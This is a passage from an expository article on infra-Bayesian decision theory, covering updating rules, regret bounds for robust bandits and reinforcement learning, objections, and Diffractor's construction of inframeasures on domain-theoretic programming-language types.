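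Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff (2007) give up consequentialism instead, as the infra-Bayesian rule does. Their agent applies Bayes' rule only to some of its distributions, which it chooses so that its original plan remains the best available. In the urn with g = 1, it could keep the distributions with x of at least 1/3. Black then has a probability of at least 1/2 and red of at least 1/3, so the agent still bets on black. This rule needs no a-measures, but the distributions it keeps depend on the plan and the available options. The infra-Bayesian update depends only on L and g, and it preserves the ranking of all the options on the event, not just the best one.

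The idea of fixing an off-event payoff is older still: Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1993 that an agent should compare options after an event by imagining the same fixed payoffs outside it. They also showed that, for an important class of beliefs, using the best payoff there amounts to keeping only the distributions that made the event most likely, as happens in the urn with g = 1. The ranking that the infra-Bayesian rule produces was therefore already known. The a-measures make it possible to store that ranking as a belief of the same kind as the original, which can then be updated again. Two updates with the same g give the same belief as a single update on both observations.

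### Updating a prior over hypotheses

Theorem 6 of the August post shows what happens to an agent with a prior over several infradistributions. It can update each hypothesis hᵢ separately and average the results, with the prior probability ζᵢ of each hypothesis multiplied by

Pᵢ = hᵢ(L + (1 − L)g) − hᵢ((1 − L)g)

and the products rescaled to sum to 1. For an ordinary distribution, Pᵢ is the probability of the observation, so the theorem includes Bayes' rule. In general, Pᵢ is the difference between the best and the worst the agent could do on the event, given its payoff elsewhere. It measures how much is at stake in the observation if the hypothesis is true.

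The same evidence can raise or lower a hypothesis's weight, depending on the stakes. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to the urn above and 1/2 to an urn with equal numbers of all three colours, and learns "not yellow". With g = 1, Pᵢ is 1 for the first urn and 2/3 for the second, so the first urn's weight rises to 3/5. With g = 0, the values are 1/3 and 2/3, so its weight falls to 1/3. The updated weights are a guide to action, not the probabilities that the hypotheses are true. A hypothesis under which the agent's choices no longer matter gets a weight of 0.

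When the prior is itself uncertain, the worst prior can differ from one option to another. The December post's infra-disintegration theorem shows that the agent can still update each hypothesis separately if it also adjusts its belief about which hypothesis holds.

### What the agent can provably learn

Dynamic consistency doesn't guarantee that an agent does well, since a consistent agent can follow a bad plan forever. Such guarantees come from learning theory, which measures an agent by its regret, the amount by which it falls short of a benchmark. In the infra-Bayesian version, a hypothesis is a set of environments, and the benchmark is the best worst-case reward available to an agent that knows which hypothesis is true.

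Gelb's 2025 introduction gives the basic result for crisp hypotheses. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies has regret that tends to zero under every hypothesis in the class as the agent gives more and more weight to the future. If a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every hypothesis a positive probability, then policies that are optimal for the prior also learn the class. This is because an optimal policy's average regret under the prior is no higher than the learner's, and its regret under any one hypothesis is at most that average divided by the hypothesis's prior probability. The original sequence had already stated the result for hypotheses built from a-measures. The result doesn't give a rate of learning or show which classes are learnable.

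Traps are the main obstacle to learning. If an action is ruinous under one hypothesis and necessary under another, an agent can't find out which is true without risking a permanent loss. Kosoy considers the absence of traps roughly sufficient for learnability. A simple case without traps is a finite set of hypotheses in which time is divided into episodes and nothing carries over from one episode to the next.

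The first explicit rates are for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, and sees an outcome each time. In Kosoy's version, each arm has a fixed but unknown convex set of outcome distributions. In every round, an adversary who knows the history and the agent's choice picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set. One of her examples involves a city's traffic lights. The average number of trips from a residential area is constant, but the split between the beach and the cinema can change from day to day, even in response to the lights, so a hypothesis specifies only the average total.

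Her algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data. It picks the one with the highest worst-case value and plays the best arm for that hypothesis until the outcomes allow it to narrow the set. The agent is thus optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what that hypothesis leaves open. After N rounds its expected regret is at most of the order of

R · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N / S

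up to logarithmic factors and a term that barely grows with N. Here D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and D_W the number of independent linear conditions that a hypothesis places on the average outcome. R and S depend on the geometry of the problem, and S is small when the sets meet the boundary of the outcome space at a shallow angle. Since total regret grows like √N, a hundred times as many rounds cut the average shortfall per round to about a tenth. The regret grows only logarithmically if there is a gap, meaning roughly that a hypothesis that is too optimistic about a bad arm always makes predictions a minimum distance from the truth.

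The assumptions are restrictive. The hypotheses must form a finite-dimensional linear family, the reward must be a convex and suitably smooth function of the outcome, and each hypothesis must constrain only the average outcome, by equations. A range such as "the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6" is an inequality, so it doesn't qualify. The restriction to equations is hard to remove. Kosoy constructs a family of problems whose limiting case has half-spaces as hypotheses, each given by a single linear inequality. As the dimension grows, the lowest achievable regret gets closer to growing in proportion to N.

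*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) allows arbitrary closed convex sets and studies which classes of them an agent can learn. The answer uses the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much regret the agent can still suffer under hypotheses that its observations barely distinguish from its current forecast. The parameter ε sets how close to the forecast these hypotheses must be. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and the agent can forecast with errors that grow more slowly than the number of rounds T, its regret is at most of order T^q for some q below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm achieves such a regret bound. The upper and lower bounds don't match, but they are close enough to determine which classes an agent can learn at such a rate.

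The forecasts come from a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecast lies outside the set it allows. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant, so no bettor can keep profiting forever. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total squared error relative to a true hypothesis stays below about 12.2 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are. This bound allows forecasts that are too optimistic. If a true hypothesis implies a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm whose actual reward is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with it. The market therefore includes an extra, pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the forecasts overestimate rewards.

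For the linear bandits, the new method reduces the factor D_Z² to D_Z. It also covers a form of reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, in which each action allows a set of possible next states and rewards. Over T episodes, the regret is of order √(H²S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, provided that in the worst case the expected reward for an episode is at most 1. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). The new algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a √T rate.

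Both papers use only crisp sets. Their algorithms don't need guaranteed utility, weights above 1 or off-event utility, so the results support worst-case reasoning over sets of distributions but provide no evidence for the machinery that distinguishes inframeasures from imprecise probability. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024), which is outside infra-Bayesianism, also uses crisp sets to derive learning bounds. It considers models trained on one distribution and deployed on another, and gives bounds with and without the assumption of realizability.

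The guarantees also require at least one set in the agent's class to contain the environment's actual behaviour. This is a much weaker requirement than having the exact environment in the class, and a partial hypothesis such as "even bits are 0" can meet it. A hypothesis that allows everything is also true, but its guarantee is worthless, so the agent's gain depends on how informative its true hypotheses are. If several are true, its average reward approaches or exceeds the highest value that any of them guarantees.

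### Objections

A reader of Gelb's introduction asked how an agent could justify a probability distribution over hypotheses if it couldn't assign probabilities within them. One reply is to start with an ideal prior that weights complete theories by simplicity. This prior would be too complex to use, but replacing each theory with a manageable set that contains it gives a prior over sets. The agent can also treat the prior as a way to decide how much regret to accept under each hypothesis, since it should expect complicated ones to take longer to learn.

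The mathematician Jobst Heitzig questioned the worst-case rule. In a comment on the August post, he suggested also studying Hurwicz's rule, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases, and Savage's minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best option in hindsight. These rules can favor different bets even in the urn example. If yellow pays nothing, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth anything from 0 to 2/3. The worst-case rule picks red. Hurwicz's rule picks black if the best case has more than half the weight. Under minimax regret the two bets tie, each with a largest shortfall of 1/3, and splitting the stake evenly is better because it halves that shortfall.

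Gelb's introduction refers to arguments by Kosoy that other decision rules reduce to the worst-case rule. For minimax regret with a fixed list of options, a-measures make the reduction easy. Let v(μ) be the value of the best option under μ. Each distribution μ is paired with b = K − v(μ), where K is a constant large enough to keep b nonnegative. The worst case of μ(f) + b is then K minus the largest shortfall of f, so maximizing it minimizes the maximum regret. This makes the belief depend on the list of options. Hurwicz's rule fits less well, because a mixture of a minimum and a maximum is generally not concave, and the duality between sets and functionals requires concavity. The December post develops a parallel theory for the purely optimistic case.

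David Matolcsi, who published a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism in 2023, doubted that the theory would describe the AI systems that matter most. He could imagine the first AI systems to threaten the world not being very coherent, and pointed out that real agents could at best approximate the infra-Bayesian ideal, as they do the Bayesian one. Kosoy guessed that understanding the ideal would still give useful insight into systems that approximate it. The regret bounds can't yet support that guess, because they apply to exact algorithms with no limit on computation.

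## Putting infradistributions on the data types of a programming language

An agent that runs on a computer has to store its beliefs as data, and it may have to act before that data is fully computed. Domain theory, a branch of mathematics that began with Dana Scott's work on the meaning of programs, treats partly computed data as objects in their own right. Diffractor's March 2021 post uses it to place inframeasures on the data types of Haskell, a programming language that computes a value only when it is needed.

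### Partly computed data

The type of truth values has three elements: true, false and "unfinished". The last, written ⊥, stands for a computation that has not yet returned a value and may never return one. Domain theory orders elements by how much information they contain, so ⊥ lies below both true and false, while true and false are not comparable.

Infinite bit strings form a tree under this order. The root is ⊥, where no bit is known. Partial strings are higher up. For example, "01, rest unfinished" lies below "010, rest unfinished" and "011, rest unfinished". The complete infinite strings are at the ends of the branches.

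A domain is an ordered set with a least element in which every chain of growing information has a limit that contains exactly the information in the chain. (The full definition uses directed sets, which slightly generalize chains.) Every element must also be the limit of its approximations, where x approximates y if every chain whose limit contains y has a member that contains x. The prefix 01 approximates every string that begins with it, because no computation can produce such a string without producing 01 on the way. An infinite string does not approximate itself, because it is the limit of its finite prefixes and none of them contains it.

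Programs correspond to Scott-continuous maps. Extending the input to such a map can add to its output but never change what it has already output, and its output on the limit of a sequence of increasingly complete inputs is the limit of its outputs on those inputs. For example, a program that searches a bit string for a 1 can answer "true" when it finds one, but it can never answer "false" for the infinite string of all zeros. A 1 might still follow any finite run of zeros, so the program's answer for each finite prefix is ⊥, and by continuity its answer for the infinite string is also ⊥.

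Domain theory also allows a type to be defined in terms of itself. A bit string is a first bit followed by another bit string, which gives the equation

D ≅ D + D

where the sum places two copies of D side by side and adds a new least element below them. To solve it, start with a one-element type and substitute repeatedly. The first substitution gives the three-element type of truth values, and the next ones give trees with 7 and 15 elements. Their limit is the full tree. The same method can solve equations in which D contains functions from D to D, but the functions between two domains don't always form a domain. Programmers who want such types therefore need a class of domains that is closed under taking function spaces (in technical terms, a Cartesian closed category).

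### Why single distributions fit badly

Suppose a program has returned true with weight 0.3 and false with weight 0.4, and the remaining 0.3 is still at ⊥, meaning unfinished. A bet on true pays 1 at true and 0 at false. It must also pay 0 at ⊥, because a Scott-continuous payoff can't be higher on partial data than on anything that data might become. So the bet is worth 0.3. If 0.2 of the unfinished weight then resolves to true, the bet's value rises to 0.5.

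More generally, Xi, Shen and Zhao (2026) prove in *Probabilistic Powerdomains of Pointed FS-Domains Are FS-Domains* that, for distributions with finitely many values, one contains at least as much information as another exactly when it can be obtained from the other by moving weight upward in the order or adding new weight. Neither step lowers the expected value of a nonnegative payoff.

The bets on true and false are worth 0.3 and 0.4, the same as the bets on rain and dry weather when the chance of rain was between 0.3 and 0.6. Holding both weather bets was worth 1, but holding both bets here is worth only 0.7, because the program may never finish.

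The trouble starts when an agent tries to combine pieces of information. Suppose two jobs are running, and each is either unfinished or done. One report gives a probability of 1/2 that only the first job is done and 1/2 that neither is. Another report says the same about the second job. At least two distributions contain the information in both reports:

- Both jobs are done with probability 1/2, and neither is done with probability 1/2.
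- Only the first job is done with probability 1/2, and only the second with probability 1/2.

No distribution that contains both reports lies below both of these. If it did, the probability that at least one job is done would be at most 1/2, because it lies below the first, and the two jobs would never both be done, because it lies below the second. But the reports require each job to be done with probability at least 1/2, so if the two are never both done, the probability that at least one is done is 1.

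So the two reports have common upper bounds but no least upper bound. In an ω-BC domain, any elements with a common upper bound have a least upper bound, and countably many pieces of information suffice to build every element. Haskell's usual type constructions stay within this class, but forming probability distributions does not.

In 1998 Achim Jung and Regina Tix asked whether any suitable class of domains is closed under both function spaces and forming distributions. *QRB-Domains and the Probabilistic Powerdomain* (2012) reported no apparent progress since then, and the question was still open when Diffractor wrote the post. Chen, Kou and Lyu answered it in August 2026, in *Finite-valuation approximable structures*, with a class that contains all the ω-BC domains. They approximate each domain in the class by maps that pass through the distributions on a finite ordered set. In October,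 Xi and colleagues proved that distributions on an FS-domain with a least element again form an FS-domain. FS-domains are one of the two largest standard classes closed under function spaces, so the result settles a version of the problem that Chen and colleagues had left open.

Programming languages with probability did not need this. *A Domain-Theoretic Approach to Statistical Programming Languages* (2021) points out that the construction works without requiring that approximations determine every element. The standard proof that two independent random draws can be made in either order then fails, but the paper restores that property by restricting which distributions it uses.

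### Smaller sets carry more information

Sets of distributions solve the problem of the two jobs without requiring a larger class of domains. The combined information is the set of all distributions in which each job is done with probability at least 1/2. A bet that at least one job is done has a worst-case value of 1/2 over this set, and a bet that both are done has a worst-case value of 0.

A smaller set rules out more distributions, so it contains more information and assigns every payoff at least as high a value. Combining two beliefs means intersecting their sets. If one forecaster puts the chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.6 and another puts it between 0.5 and 0.8, their combined belief is the interval from 0.5 to 0.6. The information they share is the convex hull of the union, from 0.3 to 0.8. Two intervals that don't overlap contradict each other and have no common upper bound among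 the crisp infradistributions. This is why an ω-BC domain requires a least upper bound only when some upper bound exists.

### Building the domain

The inframeasures of the earlier posts assign values to continuous functions, but domain theory uses Scott-continuous ones. On an ordinary space such as the interval from 0 to 1, these are the lower-semicontinuous functions, whose value at a point may jump below the values nearby but not above them. A payoff of 1 for x > 1/2 and 0 otherwise is allowed, but it would not be if the payoff at x = 1/2 were also 1. This suits computation, because a program reading the digits of x can confirm that x is above 1/2 but may never confirm that it is exactly 1/2.

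*Infra-Domain proofs 1* (Diffractor, 2021) uses a monotone convergence theorem to extend the expectation to lower-semicontinuous functions with a lower bound. Every such function is the limit of an increasing sequence of bounded continuous functions, and the values of these functions under an inframeasure rise to the value of the limit. For each function in the sequence, the proof picks an a-measure that gives nearly the worst-case value. The Lipschitz condition bounds the weights of these a-measures. If their b terms grow without bound, so do the values, and the result follows. Otherwise, some subsequence converges to an a-measure in the set. The limit function's value under this a-measure is at most the limit of the earlier worst-case values, so its worst-case value is too.

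The sequence has to increase. For ordinary distributions, the dominated convergence theorem also covers bounded functions that converge in other ways, but the proposition Kosoy proved for the post shows that this fails for infradistributions. For example, complete ignorance about a number between 0 and 1 assigns each function its minimum value. Let fₙ be 1 at 0, dip to 0 at 2⁻ⁿ, and be 1 again from 2¹⁻ⁿ onwards. Every fₙ is assigned 0, but the dip eventually passes each point, so the functions converge pointwise to the constant 1, which is assigned 1.

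The next task is to show that these functionals form an ω-BC domain. Complete lattices would have even more structure, but they require an upper bound for every pair of elements, and true and false have none. The construction works over any space X that meets three conditions:

- X is compact, which gives every Scott-continuous payoff a lower bound.
- X is second-countable, meaning that countably many open sets suffice to build all the others.
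- X is "locally hull-compact", a condition Diffractor introduced. It assigns to each set U in a suitable collection of open sets a compact set K(U) that contains it. A larger U must have a K(U) at least as large, and every neighbourhood of a point must contain some K(U) whose U contains the point.

Compact metric spaces qualify, with K(U) as the closure of U, and so do all ω-BC domains. The real line does not, because it is not compact. Diffractor needed the third condition only to show that infinite infima preserve concavity, and didn't know whether a weaker one would be enough.

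The Scott-continuous functions from such a space into [0,1] form an ω-BC domain. Its basic pieces are the functions that take a rational value on one of the countably many open sets and 0 elsewhere, and the maximum of any finite number of these functions. This domain is also an admissible space, so the Scott-continuous functionals on it form an ω-BC domain too. The inframeasures are a subset of these functionals.

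A retraction theorem shows that such a subset is itself an ω-BC domain if it contains the limit of every directed set of its members and the infimum (greatest lower bound) of every nonempty set of them. The proof adds a top element to the subset if it has none, and maps each functional x to r(x), the infimum of the members above x. If a chain of functionals has limit x, the limit of their images is a member above x, so it is at least r(x). It can't be higher, because r preserves order. The map is therefore Scott-continuous, and the subset inherits the structure of the larger domain.

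The infimum of infinitely many beliefs can't always be computed pointwise, because the result may not be Scott-continuous. For example, for each of the points 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, take the belief that is certain of that point. The pointwise infimum of these beliefs maps a function f to its infimum on the points. Each function min(1, kx) has infimum 0 on the points, but as k increases these functions increase to a function that is 1 everywhere except at 0, which has infimum 1 on the points. The correct infimum of the beliefs maps f to its infimum on the points together with 0.

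The Lipschitz constant is also a difficulty, because an infinite infimum of Lipschitz functionals need not be Lipschitz. For example, the curve √t is an infimum of lines but is not Lipschitz. Diffractor therefore fixed the constant at 1, so that no limit or infimum can exceed it. This excludes some beliefs that updating produces, such as the one from the urn with a payoff of 1/2 on yellow, which had a weight of 3/2. Multiplying its values by 2/3 brings its weight down to 1 and leaves the ranking of bets unchanged, but a sure payoff of 1 is then worth only 2/3. Diffractor suggested that scaling the Lipschitz constant to 1 might be a better normalization than fixing the value of the constant function 1.

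The 1-Lipschitz inframeasures pass the test, as do the crisp and C-additive infradistributions and the 1-Lipschitz homogeneous and cohomogeneous ones. Diffractor left open whether the sharp ones do. An infimum of sharp infradistributions should be the minimum over the smallest compact set that contains all of their compact sets, but outside Hausdorff spaces an intersection of compact sets need not be compact, so a smallest one may not exist. This problem does not arise on ω-BC domains, because one can add to each compact set everything above it without changing any minimum, and intersections of these enlarged sets are compact.

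"Take the inframeasures over D", written □D, can now appear in recursive definitions along with sums, products and function spaces. For example, an environment could have the type

E ≅ [A → □(O × E)]

It takes an action from A and returns an inframeasure over the next observation in O and the rest of the environment.

### When the order of choices matters

To chain uncertain programs, a language needs two operations that satisfy certain laws and together make □ a monad. Daniel Filan conjectured that □ was one, and Diffractor confirmed it:

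unit(x)(f) = f(x)

bind(ψ, K)(f) = ψ(x ↦ K(x)(f))

The unit turns a definite value x into certainty about x. Bind takes an uncertain input ψ and a program K that returns an inframeasure for each x. To evaluate a function f of the program's output, bind applies K(x) to f for each x, then applies ψ to the resulting values.

For inframeasures, the order of two steps can matter even if neither uses the other's result. Suppose x is a fair coin toss, y is a completely unknown bit, and the payoff is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If the program draws x first, the worst y for each x is the opposite bit, so the worst-case expected payoff is 0. If it draws y first, the coin matches with probability 1/2 whatever y is, so the worst-case expected payoff is 1/2. The right order depends on whether the coin toss can influence y.

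Diffractor later defined a product of crisp infradistributions that does not depend on order. It contains the joint distributions in which conditioning on y keeps the distribution of x in its original set, and conditioning on x keeps the distribution of y in its own. In the example, this makes the coin independent of y, so the prize is worth 1/2. An older symmetric construction, the free product, restricts only the separate distributions of x and y. It allows y to be the opposite of x, so the prize is worth 0.

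In a programming language, order dependence makes it harder to rearrange code safely. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) compares two programs that toss a fair coin. On heads, an unknown bit chooses red or green, and on tails, an unknown bit chooses red or blue. One program uses the same bit in both cases, while the other uses a separate bit for each. If green scores 1, red 1/2 and blue 0, the worst-case expected score is 1/2 with one bit. With separate bits it is 1/4, because the worst case is red on heads and blue on tails. Yet the two programs must be equal in any language where the order of independent steps doesn't matter and the usual rules for if-then-else hold.

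They solve this by naming each unknown choice, which shows whether two choices are the same. This restores order independence and gives bounds at least as tight as those from ordinary convex sets. But their language doesn't allow recursion or the use of functions as data, whereas Diffractor's construction allows both.

### Overlap with earlier work

Computer scientists were already combining chance with choices by an unknown environment. Like the infra-Bayesian posts, their "demonic" models assume that the environment makes the worst choice. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan, and separately Regina Tix, Klaus Keimel and Gordon Plotkin, used convex sets of distributions on domains. Jean Goubault-Larrecq instead used functionals called previsions, which he introduced in 2007.

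Goubault-Larrecq (2024), in *Isomorphism Theorems between Models of Mixed Choice (Revised)*, proves that under mild conditions on the space the two approaches are equivalent. His 2017 version contained a faulty proof, and the revision proves a slightly less general lemma in its place. In the demonic case, a normalized prevision F is Scott-continuous and satisfies

F(af) = aF(f), F(f + g) ≥ F(f) + F(g), F(1 + f) = 1 + F(f)

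for nonnegative functions f and g and numbers a ≥ 0. Crisp infradistributions have the same properties, so on the spaces where both theories apply they are essentially the same objects. If the last equation is weakened to F(1 + f) ≤ 1 + F(f), total weights below 1 are allowed, which covers the 1-Lipschitz homogeneous class.

The domain theory post adds guaranteed utility and a single closure test for many classes of belief, but guaranteed utility often reduces to ordinary probability. Diffractor later noted that if payoffs lie in [0,1] and λ + b is at most 1, an a-measure amounts to a probability distribution over the original outcomes and two extra ones, a sure win worth 1 and a sure loss worth 0. For example, the a-measure with weight 0.5 on rain and b = 0.2 becomes a 50% chance of rain, a 20% chance of a win and a 30% chance of a loss.

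The post defined inframeasures on domains only as functionals, without proving that sets of a-measures could represent them. Diffractor supplied the proof later by adapting a theorem of Walter Roth. If a concave Scott-continuous functional ψ lies below a convex functional φ, some affine Scott-continuous functional lies between them. To recover ψ's value at a function f, let φ equal ψ(f) for every function at or below f and infinity elsewhere. The affine functional then equals ψ(f) at f and is at least ψ everywhere, so it is an a-measure that attains the worst case at f. Keimel had proved a similar "sandwich theorem" in 2008 for functionals without a constant term.

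The post contains no code, because Diffractor did not know Haskell and used the fit with domain theory as a proxy for an implementation. Writing the basic operations would be easy, because Haskell's continuation monad already has the same unit and bind, and Jared Tobin has used functionals of this type for ordinary distributions. But Haskell's type checker can't verify that a functional is concave or 1-Lipschitz, so the programmer would have to guarantee these properties or use a language with more expressive types, such as Agda or Coq. The domain structure also doesn't make the worst case quick to compute. A countable set of simple functionals can approximate any inframeasure on an ω-BC domain, but the theorem doesn't limit how many a good approximation needs.
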